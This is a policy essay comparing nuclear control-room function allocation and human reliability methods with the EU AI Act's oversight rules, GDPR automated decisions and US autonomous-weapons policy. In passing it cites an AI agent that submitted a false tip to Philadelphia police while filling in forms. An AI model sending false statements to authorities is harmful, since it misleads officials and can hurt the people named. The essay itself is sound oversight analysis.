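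American practice leaves more open to argument. ANSI/ANS-58.8, a standard from the American Nuclear Society, gives minimum times that designers should allow for safety-related operator actions. These times are deliberately longer than a competent operator should need. In NUREG-0711, the NRC lists the 1994 edition among the documents that applicants may use. The experts who met in 2004 doubted that the standard suited fires. According to the NRC's account, the standard's data were limited and too broad, its times were probably too cautious for most of the actions in question, and its technical basis was unclear.

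The NRC's fire guidance has no 30-minute threshold. The NRC expects a simple justification when operators have several hours for a straightforward job. When they have tens of minutes at most for a complicated job, it expects much more rigorous analysis and warns that the test may be impossible to pass.

The British rule is cruder, and it could force a company to automate something that a crew would have handled well. But a designer who wants to avoid paying for automation can't get around it by shaving a few minutes off an estimate. The word "typically" leaves some room for negotiation, but whoever wants an exception has to justify it.

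### The British preference for engineered protection

Under the main British principle on allocation, designers should minimize "dependence on human action to maintain and recover a stable, safe state". They must also support whatever split they choose with evidence. ONR's guidance on procedures puts passive measures, which work without anyone or anything having to act, at the top of its order of preference. A company that wants to rely on people following instructions must show that the better options aren't reasonably practicable. The more risk reduction it claims from the human action, the more evidence it needs.

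ONR treats reliance on a person as a drawback that the designer has to justify, whereas people who propose human approval for AI systems usually think of the person as an added safeguard. The two views are compatible if the approval step is added to protection that works without it. But a nuclear inspector would be hard to persuade to accept an approval step that replaces a technical limit.

ONR tells inspectors to challenge companies that allocate functions using only a list like Fitts's. A company should set its criteria before it allocates anything, so that it can't choose them later to fit the answer. It should also review allocations inherited from older designs. This requirement is stricter than the American position on existing practice.

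The guide also lists biases that can affect how designers assign functions. They may automate something because a commercial product includes the feature, or choose whatever is cheapest over the plant's life. They may give work to operators because it is hard to prove that software is safe. Or they may assume that if the technology can't reliably perform a function, an operator can. This last mistake is easy to make with AI. A company that doesn't trust a model's judgment might add a human reviewer without checking whether the reviewer's judgment is any better.

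ONR also wants companies to look for functions that conflict. One example in the guide is an automatic lock that protects a vital area from intruders. In an accident, an operator may need to get into the same area quickly to work safety equipment by hand. A team that examined the lock and the operator's task separately could approve both and miss the conflict.

### How often people fail

The timing test gives a yes-or-no answer. Risk analysts also want a human error probability, which is the estimated chance that a person will fail at a particular task under stated conditions. They combine it with the chances that pumps and valves will fail in a model of the whole plant.

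One common approach starts from a base error rate and adjusts it. SPAR-H, a method that Gertman and colleagues published for the NRC in 2005, starts with a 1 in 100 chance of error for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for a simple action. The analyst then multiplies that rate by factors for conditions such as stress, complexity, training and time pressure. High stress doubles the rate for a diagnosis and moderate complexity doubles it again, which gives 4 in 100. Two analysts who disagree about whether a situation is "moderately" or "highly" complex will get different error rates.

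Another approach uses the time that crews take to respond. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* lists the quantities behind a method called HCR/ORE, short for human cognitive reliability and operator reliability experiment. The analyst takes the whole time window and subtracts the delay before the operators get a cue and the time they need to carry out the action. What is left, T, is the time for thinking. The analyst compares it with the median response time, T½, within which half of crews would have worked out what to do:

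chance of failing to respond in time = 1 − Φ( ln(T / T½) / σ )

Here σ measures how widely crews' response times vary on a logarithmic scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability.

In the valve example, the alarm sounds at the start and the physical work takes 15 of the 40 minutes, so T is 25 minutes. The crew spent 7 minutes on diagnosis and briefing, and an analyst might take that as the median. If σ is 0.4, the chance of failure is about 1 in 1,400. If σ is 0.7, it is about 1 in 29. The two results differ only because of the assumption about how much crews vary, which one drill with one crew cannot test.

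Serious accidents are rare, so analysts have few real failures to count. They rely on simulators, expert judgment and data from other kinds of work. Errors also tend to cluster, because a crew that has misunderstood the situation is likely to get the next step wrong too. The 2004 panel considered aiming for something like 95% confidence that an action would fail at most once in a hundred attempts, but concluded that specific numerical goals weren't practical. The NRC still requires estimates of how often an action will fail, mainly because they help it decide which actions deserve attention, and a ranking can be useful even when the individual numbers may be wrong by a factor of ten. It tells applicants to check the assumptions behind the estimates in a simulator.

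### Trying out the whole design

In the final test, which the NRC calls integrated system validation, full crews work through normal operation, equipment failures and accidents in a simulator of the finished control room.

The NRC sets conditions on the test to keep a company from fooling itself. The testers may work for the company, but they must never have been on the design team. The participants must be the kind of people who will run the plant, such as licensed operators. The company can't use its instructors or pick crews for their good reputation. Participants get normal training but can't rehearse the test scenarios. The simulator must reproduce room noise and display delays, and the trials must include the smallest permitted crew and shift handovers.

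The testers record what happens to the plant and whether the operators complete their tasks. They also measure workload and situation awareness, which is how accurately the operators understand the plant's state. The company decides beforehand which measures the design must pass and what counts as passing. If a crew fails one of these, the company must resolve the problem before accepting the design. It must also allow for performance varying more in real operation than in the test.

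The results probably still overstate how well operators would perform in a real plant. Operators in a simulator know someone is watching and may want to do well. They also don't have a manager worrying about lost production, a difference the NRC gives as an example of a limitation companies should report. ONR expects similar trials for a new reactor's control room, and it wants companies to keep monitoring an allocation once it is in use because some problems appear only then.

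Another limit is harder to remove, because a simulator trial can only contain events that somebody thought of. It therefore tests least well how operators handle events that the designers didn't foresee. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020) gives such events as one reason for keeping people in highly automated plants.

The trial also works best when the division of labor is fixed. Some newer systems change how much they automate as they run, such as by taking on more when the operator seems overloaded. In *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes checked the NRC's guidance line by line and found it insufficient for reviewing decisions to allocate functions to such systems.

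### What an AI oversight rule could copy

For an important human action, a nuclear regulator obtains a statement of what the action is, a time budget, evidence from trials and a record of reasons. A rule on human approval of AI decisions could require all four.

"Before the agent sends a form to a public authority, an employee checks that its statements are true" names an action that someone could test, whereas "A person oversees the agent" does not. The employee's check would have applied to the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

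The time budget for that check would differ from a reactor's. A web form can usually wait, so the time available may be a day, or less once forms start to pile up. The time required is more informative. Finding out whether an agent has information about a homicide might take ten minutes. If the employer allows thirty seconds, the reviewer has time to click the button but not to check the statement.

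Trials should be easier to run than in the nuclear industry. A company could slip invented false tips into an ordinary day's forms without warning the reviewers and count how many they caught. Someone who hadn't built the system would set the pass mark beforehand and run the trial. A reactor crew can work through only a limited number of simulated accidents, but reviewers could see hundreds of test forms in a month, enough to measure an error rate that nuclear analysts usually have to estimate.

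The record would explain why forms addressed to the police need a person's approval and search boxes don't, and what else the company considered. If the company let the agent fill in search boxes because a particular model had rarely misused them in testing, whoever replaces that model will know to repeat the test.

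## What the EU AI Act's human oversight rules demand, and of whom

Nuclear regulators expect a company to identify the operator actions that safety depends on and to show that somebody can perform them. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems, but it lists almost no decisions that a person must approve first. The company that builds the system mainly decides which ones need approval. In July 2026 the EU postponed the oversight rules, and the earliest now take effect on December 2, 2027.

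The Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them professionally. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer. Most of the oversight rules apply to providers, because the Act follows EU product safety law, which puts most duties on whoever supplies the product.

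### Which systems the rules cover

The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products that need an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices, or because they help keep such products safe. Others are high-risk because their intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. An agent that fills in web forms does not fall under Annex III just because one form goes to the police, so the Act would not have required anyone to check the false tip in Philadelphia.

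A system on the list can still be exempt under Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives in full. The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. It applies where a system meets one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
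- it looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The law firm Freshfields gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Software that only copied details from job applications into a table might therefore be exempt, but software that ranked the applicants would not be, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

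The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document the assessment, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The July 2026 amendments shortened the registration form, and providers no longer have to include a summary of their grounds. The reasons remain in the provider's files, which the public can't read.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the exemption does not account for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A provider may intend its system only to support a recruiter's judgment, but the recruiter may follow whatever the system suggests. Laux and Ruschemeier would let a provider claim the exemption only after considering this risk.

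Under draft guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026, a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox says the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because a reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. Freshfields adds that the draft takes a similarly broad view of AI agents whose actions are interconnected. Only a separable component that does procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose, can fall outside the rules.

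Article 6(3) resembles function allocation more than any other part of the Act, because it depends on the particular task a system does. Otherwise the Act classifies whole systems. A hiring system may read applications, score them, schedule interviews and send rejections, and the oversight rules apply to the whole system without distinguishing the rejections from the scheduling.

### What the provider must make possible

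The July 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, the main provision on oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives all five paragraphs as they stood afterwards.

Under Article 14(1), providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Laux and Ruschemeier take effectiveness to be the legal standard. On their reading, a provider that never checked whether its measures worked would not have complied. But Article 14 does not explain how to measure effectiveness.

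The aim of human oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph concentrates on risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity. To that extent the Act resembles British nuclear practice, where people supplement engineered protection.

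Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior;
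- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

All five are abilities, so a recruiter could have every one of them and still let the system send four hundred rejections without opening a single application. The recruiter must be able to reverse a rejection, but paragraph 4 doesn't require the system to wait for anyone before sending it. The paragraph is compatible with human approval, human supervision, a stop control and review after the fact, and it doesn't specify which to use.

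A provider may decide under paragraph 3 that a recruiter should confirm each rejection. If it writes this into the instructions for use, the deployer has to follow them. The Act can therefore make human approval binding for a particular decision, but usually only because a provider has asked for it. A provider that expects customers to dislike the delay has a commercial reason not to ask for approval.

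### Decisions that must wait for a person

Paragraph 5 is the exception because it requires human approval, in the strict sense, of a specific decision. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner.

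The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the settings in which a false match could do the most harm. The exemption isn't automatic, but a government that wants to avoid the rule can legislate for it.

The preamble to the Act also makes the rule easier to satisfy. One of the two people may be the person operating the system, and an automatic log may be enough evidence that they checked separately. Such a log can record that both people entered a confirmation, but not whether either looked carefully at the faces.

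Article 26(10) sets a separate rule for police searches of recorded images. Police who use biometric identification to search for a particular suspect must request authorization from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review, either beforehand or up to 48 hours later. They don't need authorization to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offense. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using the system for that search and delete the linked personal data. They also may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the system's output.

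Article 5 mostly bans police from using live identification in public places, and each permitted use needs advance authorization except in urgent cases. Under both of these rules, the authority approves the use of the tool, whereas paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm the tool's result. All three rules concern biometric identification. For the other uses in Annex III, such as school exams and asylum claims, the Act doesn't name any decision that a person must approve before it takes effect.

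### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the employer's own duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

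Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An employer could give one recruiter two thousand ranked applications to review a day. Someone could argue that this recruiter lacks the "necessary support", but the Act doesn't limit the caseload or require an estimate of how long a proper check takes.

This division of duties fits poorly with psychologists' findings on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list causes that include tiredness, workload, training, accountability and screen design. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the deployer's duty to supply competent, trained people as also covering automation bias.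 That reading is plausible but untested.

The 2026 amendments weakened a more general duty about staff knowledge of AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendments kept the stricter requirement for people assigned to oversee high-risk systems.

### Automated decisions under data protection and credit law

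The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to reserving decisions for people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. An employer whose software rejects applicants by itself may therefore break the GDPR while complying with Article 14 of the AI Act.

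As exceptions, a machine may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In these cases, the required human review happens after the decision and only if the person asks for it.

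A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding an employee who agrees with whatever the machine recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

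Having a person formally in charge is therefore not enough. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's requirements on automation bias and staff competence and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so its effect on an employer that scores and rejects applicants itself is less certain. The court also didn't specify how much independent checking a person must do for a decision to count as human.

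Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In late 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that, according to the law firm Steptoe, would have significantly altered the EU's approach to automated decisions. A draft compromise in the Council, where member governments negotiate, appeared to remove the changes to the article's structure, which the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June the proposal was still on its way to the European Parliament, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

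Consumers who apply for credit also have rights under a 2023 directive, which as adopted required member states to apply its rules from November 20, 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether an applicant can repay, the applicant can demand human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The right is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it applies even when the decision isn't based solely on automated processing. But the lender can refuse the credit first, and nobody has to review the refusal unless the applicant asks.

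### How EU law compares with the nuclear steps

In nuclear terms, some of these provisions are mandatory allocations to a person, but more of them describe a residual human role.

| EU provision | Nearest part of the 1983 procedure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two people confirm a biometric match | Step 3: a person is mandatory | National or EU law can waive it for police and border work |
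| An authority approves a police search of recorded images | Step 3 | Police can ask up to 48 hours later |
| No significant decision by a machine alone (GDPR) | Step 3 | Exceptions for contract, law and consent |
| Overseers can understand, monitor and interpret the system | Steps 11 and 17: cognitive support and the residual human role | No requirement to give people tasks that keep them in practice |
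| Overseers can override or stop the system | Steps 3 and 17: on/off control and the residual human role | No estimate of the time available |
| Deployers assign competent, trained people | The test of crew, training and supervision | The deployer judges its own arrangements |
| A consumer can ask for review of a credit decision | None | The person affected starts the process |

The last row shows that the nuclear method has gaps too. Its designers wanted to run a plant safely, and that work doesn't involve applicants who deserve a hearing. The Act has no equivalent to the comparison of people and machines in steps 5 to 8.

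The omission of step 4 is more serious. Once the nuclear panel has decided that a function needs a person, specialists advise on whether a person could do it, and if not, the designers must change the function. The Act's requirement of effective oversight could in principle have the same result, because a provider may not sell a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee. But the Act doesn't require anyone to check this for each function, and it has no equivalent of repartition, in which designers split up a function they can't allocate as a whole.

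Under Article 9, providers must test their systems before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, partly to establish that the systems meet the Act's requirements. A strict regulator could read this as requiring a trial of human oversight, but the provider would run that trial before it knew how many cases an employer would give each recruiter. For most systems in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to review that assessment before the system goes on sale.

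### Is Article 14 too vague?

Laux and Ruschemeier, legal scholars, think the duty to keep people aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves that the overseer lacked it. They expect courts to rely on experts, who might examine the time stamps on a series of decisions for signs that the overseer wasn't paying attention. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as merely a requirement to give notice, such as an on-screen warning that people tend to trust computers too much.

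It may also be unclear what the overseer should have decided. In one of their examples, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the system selects four men and three women for interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. An overseer could see this as discrimination or as a difference of one person, and the provider's threshold isn't decisive under discrimination law. To show that the overseer had trusted the machine too much, an expert would first have to show that the machine was wrong.

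Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass. They compare two ways of checking compliance. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer is trained and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, people would oversee the system for a set period while researchers counted how many bad outputs the overseers noticed and correctly overrode. The empirical test is close to what the US nuclear regulator requires of control-room crews.

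The checklist is cheap, but a company could tick every item and still have overseers who catch no errors. Trials are expensive and need skilled people to run them, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding a trial when the answers aren't clear enough. But a checklist can produce clear answers that don't show whether oversight works, so a regulator would also need to order trials where a failure of oversight would do serious harm.

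There is a reasonable case for leaving Article 14 flexible. It has to cover both a vehicle safety system, which may need continuous attention, and a hiring system, whose overseer may need to think carefully about fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that fixed measures for every use would miss important differences. The psychology of automation bias is also unsettled. A provider that pushed too hard against the bias could make people reject good advice, which also causes harm, as when an applicant loses a job because a recruiter distrusted an accurate system. Small companies would struggle with detailed rules, although Langer and colleagues point out that they also struggle when they can't tell what the law requires.

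These arguments support flexibility about which measures a company uses, but they are less persuasive as reasons not to ask whether the measures work. The US nuclear regulator lets a company choose its own safety margin but still expects proof that crews can do the job. The Act could likewise let an employer decide how its recruiters check rejections and still require evidence that they notice bad ones.

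### Standards, guidance and the new timetable

A harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request, could supply some of what the Act leaves out. Companies don't have to follow it, but once the EU has published a reference to it, those that do are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency offered its own guideline on oversight for use in the meantime (AESIA, 2025). The agency still expected a single standard to cover oversight, logging and transparency.

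Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published it for comment on August 7, 2026, with a deadline of October 7. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes subjects a nuclear engineer would recognize, such as "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict" and "testing for automation bias". It also has a heading for cases where people can't technically intervene in real time. If the final wording requires providers to estimate reaction times and test people against them, it would fill much of the gap at step 4.

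The draft standard groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, with no category for approval before an action. The closest heading, in the part on biometric identification, covers technical means of preventing unreviewed results. The standard may therefore do more to improve supervision and review than to settle which decisions need approval.

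The Commission's guidance on the high-risk categories is also late. It was due by February 2, 2026, but the Commission released its draft on May 19, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Companies had until July 23 to comment, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and leave the requirements for high-risk systems, including oversight, to later guidelines. Under the July amendments, those later guidelines must also cover the deployer's duties in Article 26.

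The missing standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) moved the start of the rules for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on August 2, 2028. The regulation also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14 and requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to machinery law by the same date. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit the oversight requirement where product law already gives equivalent protection.

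Systems already on the market when the rules start are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sells its first copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies to private employers without meeting Article 14. A provider that replaces the underlying model every few months will find it harder to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly.

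## What US policy means by appropriate levels of human judgment in weapons

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military purposes. The main US rule on weapons that choose their own targets is an internal Department of Defense policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023, adding a flowchart, a working group and some ethical principles. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

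The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the abilities listed in Article 14 of the EU Act, this design requirement makes human judgment possible without requiring anyone to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "judgment" covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't mean manual control of it. A commander who studies an area, decides that a weapon is suitable and launches it may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then finds its own targets. The primer adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

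Officials sometimes describe the policy differently. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If that means a person approves each target, it is wrong, because the directive defines a class of weapons that need no such approval and sets out how to get one into service.

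### Semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target:

| Kind of weapon | What the person does | If nobody does anything more |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects a target or a specific group of targets | The weapon attacks only what the person selected |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon and can stop its attacks | The weapon selects and attacks targets |
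| Autonomous, without supervision | Activates the weapon | The weapon selects and attacks targets |

Semi-autonomous weapons are the closest match to human approval, but only a rough one. The operator approves the target, while the machine may find and rank the candidates, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the missile will detect only the targets they selected. The definition sets no minimum time for selecting a target, and journalists have reported cases in which people spent only seconds on each target that software suggested.

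An operator can select a whole group of targets at once, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, since the software would have to decide which tanks in the area are the ones the operator chose. The article also describes the limit on how broad a group can be as unclear, but the directive is firmer than the article suggests, because it does not count a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, as a specific group.

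The classification also depends on how the department intends to use a weapon. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission alone. In 2023 the defense company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A change of instructions could therefore turn the same drone from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The directive forbids commanders to make that change without the approval an autonomous weapon would need, but that rule may be the only barrier.

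### Who approves the weapon, and when nobody has to

The approvals the directive does require mostly concern the weapon as a whole, long before anyone fires it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it for operational use. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

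In the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment when forces use the weapon as planned, and that it accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets. The weapon must finish an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator. In the second review, the officials check that tests have shown that the controls, tactics and training allow appropriate human judgment. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. If engineers later substantially change its algorithms, or forces give it very different missions or targets, it may need both reviews again.

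Four groups of weapons don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, which the directive calls "time-critical or saturation attacks";
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
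- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions also apply only to weapons that target equipment, but equipment can have people inside. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft with crew aboard.

All four groups still have to meet the design duty and go through testing and legal review. The exemption for fast attacks resembles the British nuclear convention that safety systems should act automatically when operators would have too little time. However, an unnecessary reactor shutdown mostly costs the owner money, while an interceptor fired unnecessarily can kill an aircrew. Lack of time is a good reason to automate the shot, but a weaker reason to skip a review that takes place months or years earlier. The department may have been relying on its long experience with such defenses, but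 the exemption would also apply to a new one.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define. The design duty still applies, but the senior officials no longer have to check that the weapon meets it. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), Congress has since required the department to notify the congressional defense committees of a waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, describe the weapon, and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

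The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Its requirement to allow human judgment would therefore not cover an AI agent that disabled a power grid by breaking into its computers, though other rules might apply.

The last exclusion probably covers much of the software that recommends targets. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran. If a person picks each target from a list made by such a model, the missile is semi-autonomous, and the directive hardly addresses the list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole sequence, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

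### Why "appropriate" has no fixed meaning

*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a U.S. government paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and the circumstances, and "even across different functions in a weapon system".

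That last phrase resembles the nuclear approach. The 1983 panel would have considered recognizing a vehicle, deciding whether an attack on it would be lawful, timing the shot and calling it off as separate functions. But the directive doesn't require anyone to write down what level of judgment is appropriate for each function, or why. The paper makes a good case against setting one level for all weapons, but it doesn't explain why the department shouldn't have to state the level for a particular weapon.

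### The whole engagement as the unit

Under the directive, people can exercise judgment when they design a weapon, authorize it, deploy it or fire it. Suppose the brigade's drones are fully autonomous. The designers have decided what the software will treat as a tank, and senior officials have decided which missions the drones may fly. The commander decides to send them to a valley for half an hour. The software then classifies a vehicle there as a tank, and a drone attacks it.

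Each of these people makes a real decision, but with different information. The designers may know which farm vehicles the sensor mistakes for tanks, but not that there are farms in the valley. The commander knows what the valley looked like 20 minutes ago, but nobody knows what is in front of the drone when it attacks.

In the terms of nuclear function allocation, the department treats the whole engagement as the function to be allocated, and human judgment at one point can make up for its absence at another. Pulliam and colleagues reasoned similarly about automatic safety systems. The difficulty in both cases is that the designers aren't there when something unforeseen happens.

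A panel following the 1983 steps could split the engagement into separate functions. It might let the drones recognize vehicles automatically but require a person to confirm that no civilians have entered the valley. If the drones had no radio link, nobody could do that during the attack, and the function would go back to the designers. They could add a link, or make the area so small and the flight so short that the commander's last look was still reliable.

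The directive's limits on time and area can help, because tighter limits make it more likely that the weapon will meet the situation the commander judged at launch. The 2018 US paper mentions a cease-fire as something that might change after an attack has begun. But the limits only have to be consistent with the commander's intentions, so a commander who intends a weapon to search a large area for a day could still comply.

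### What a nuclear reviewer would ask for

A nuclear reviewer would find much of the directive familiar, including its requirements for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, certified training for operators, and controls that make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. The commission's staff would also want to know how long the operator has to stop an attack. An operator-supervised weapon must let someone do so "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which implies a time limit, but the directive doesn't require a calculation of the time available or a trial of how long crews need.

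The directive also contains no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the reviewer to apply, though it makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on them. "Sufficient confidence" could therefore mean that operators stop nine bad attacks out of ten, or half of them.

Parts of the nuclear standard would be hard to apply to weapons. A reactor usually has a safe state, whereas a defensive weapon that does nothing may let an attack through. The directive therefore specifies that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A pass mark for weapons would need to account for attackers missed as well as wrong targets engaged.

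The lack of an outside reviewer is harder to excuse. All the officials who approve a weapon work for the department that wants it, as do the members of the working group that advises them. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) found that it still disclosed little. Some secrecy is legitimate, since an enemy who knew what made a drone turn back would imitate it, but outside reviewers with security clearances could still examine the evidence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department must report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, but the department doesn't need Congress's agreement before it approves or deploys one.

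### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for controllable systems, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition fits supervising and stopping a system better than approving its decisions.

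The 90 days ended on September 3. As of early December, the department had not published a revised text, so the 2023 version remained the public one. Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. It aims to have a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

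In a letter to the defense secretary, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision of the directive could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He added that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that an ally would close its bases to US forces. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less worried about changes to the directive because the military wants weapons that work reliably. His reasoning probably holds for weapons that miss, but it is less reassuring about a weapon that reliably hits a target its software has misidentified. Horowitz also wanted Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

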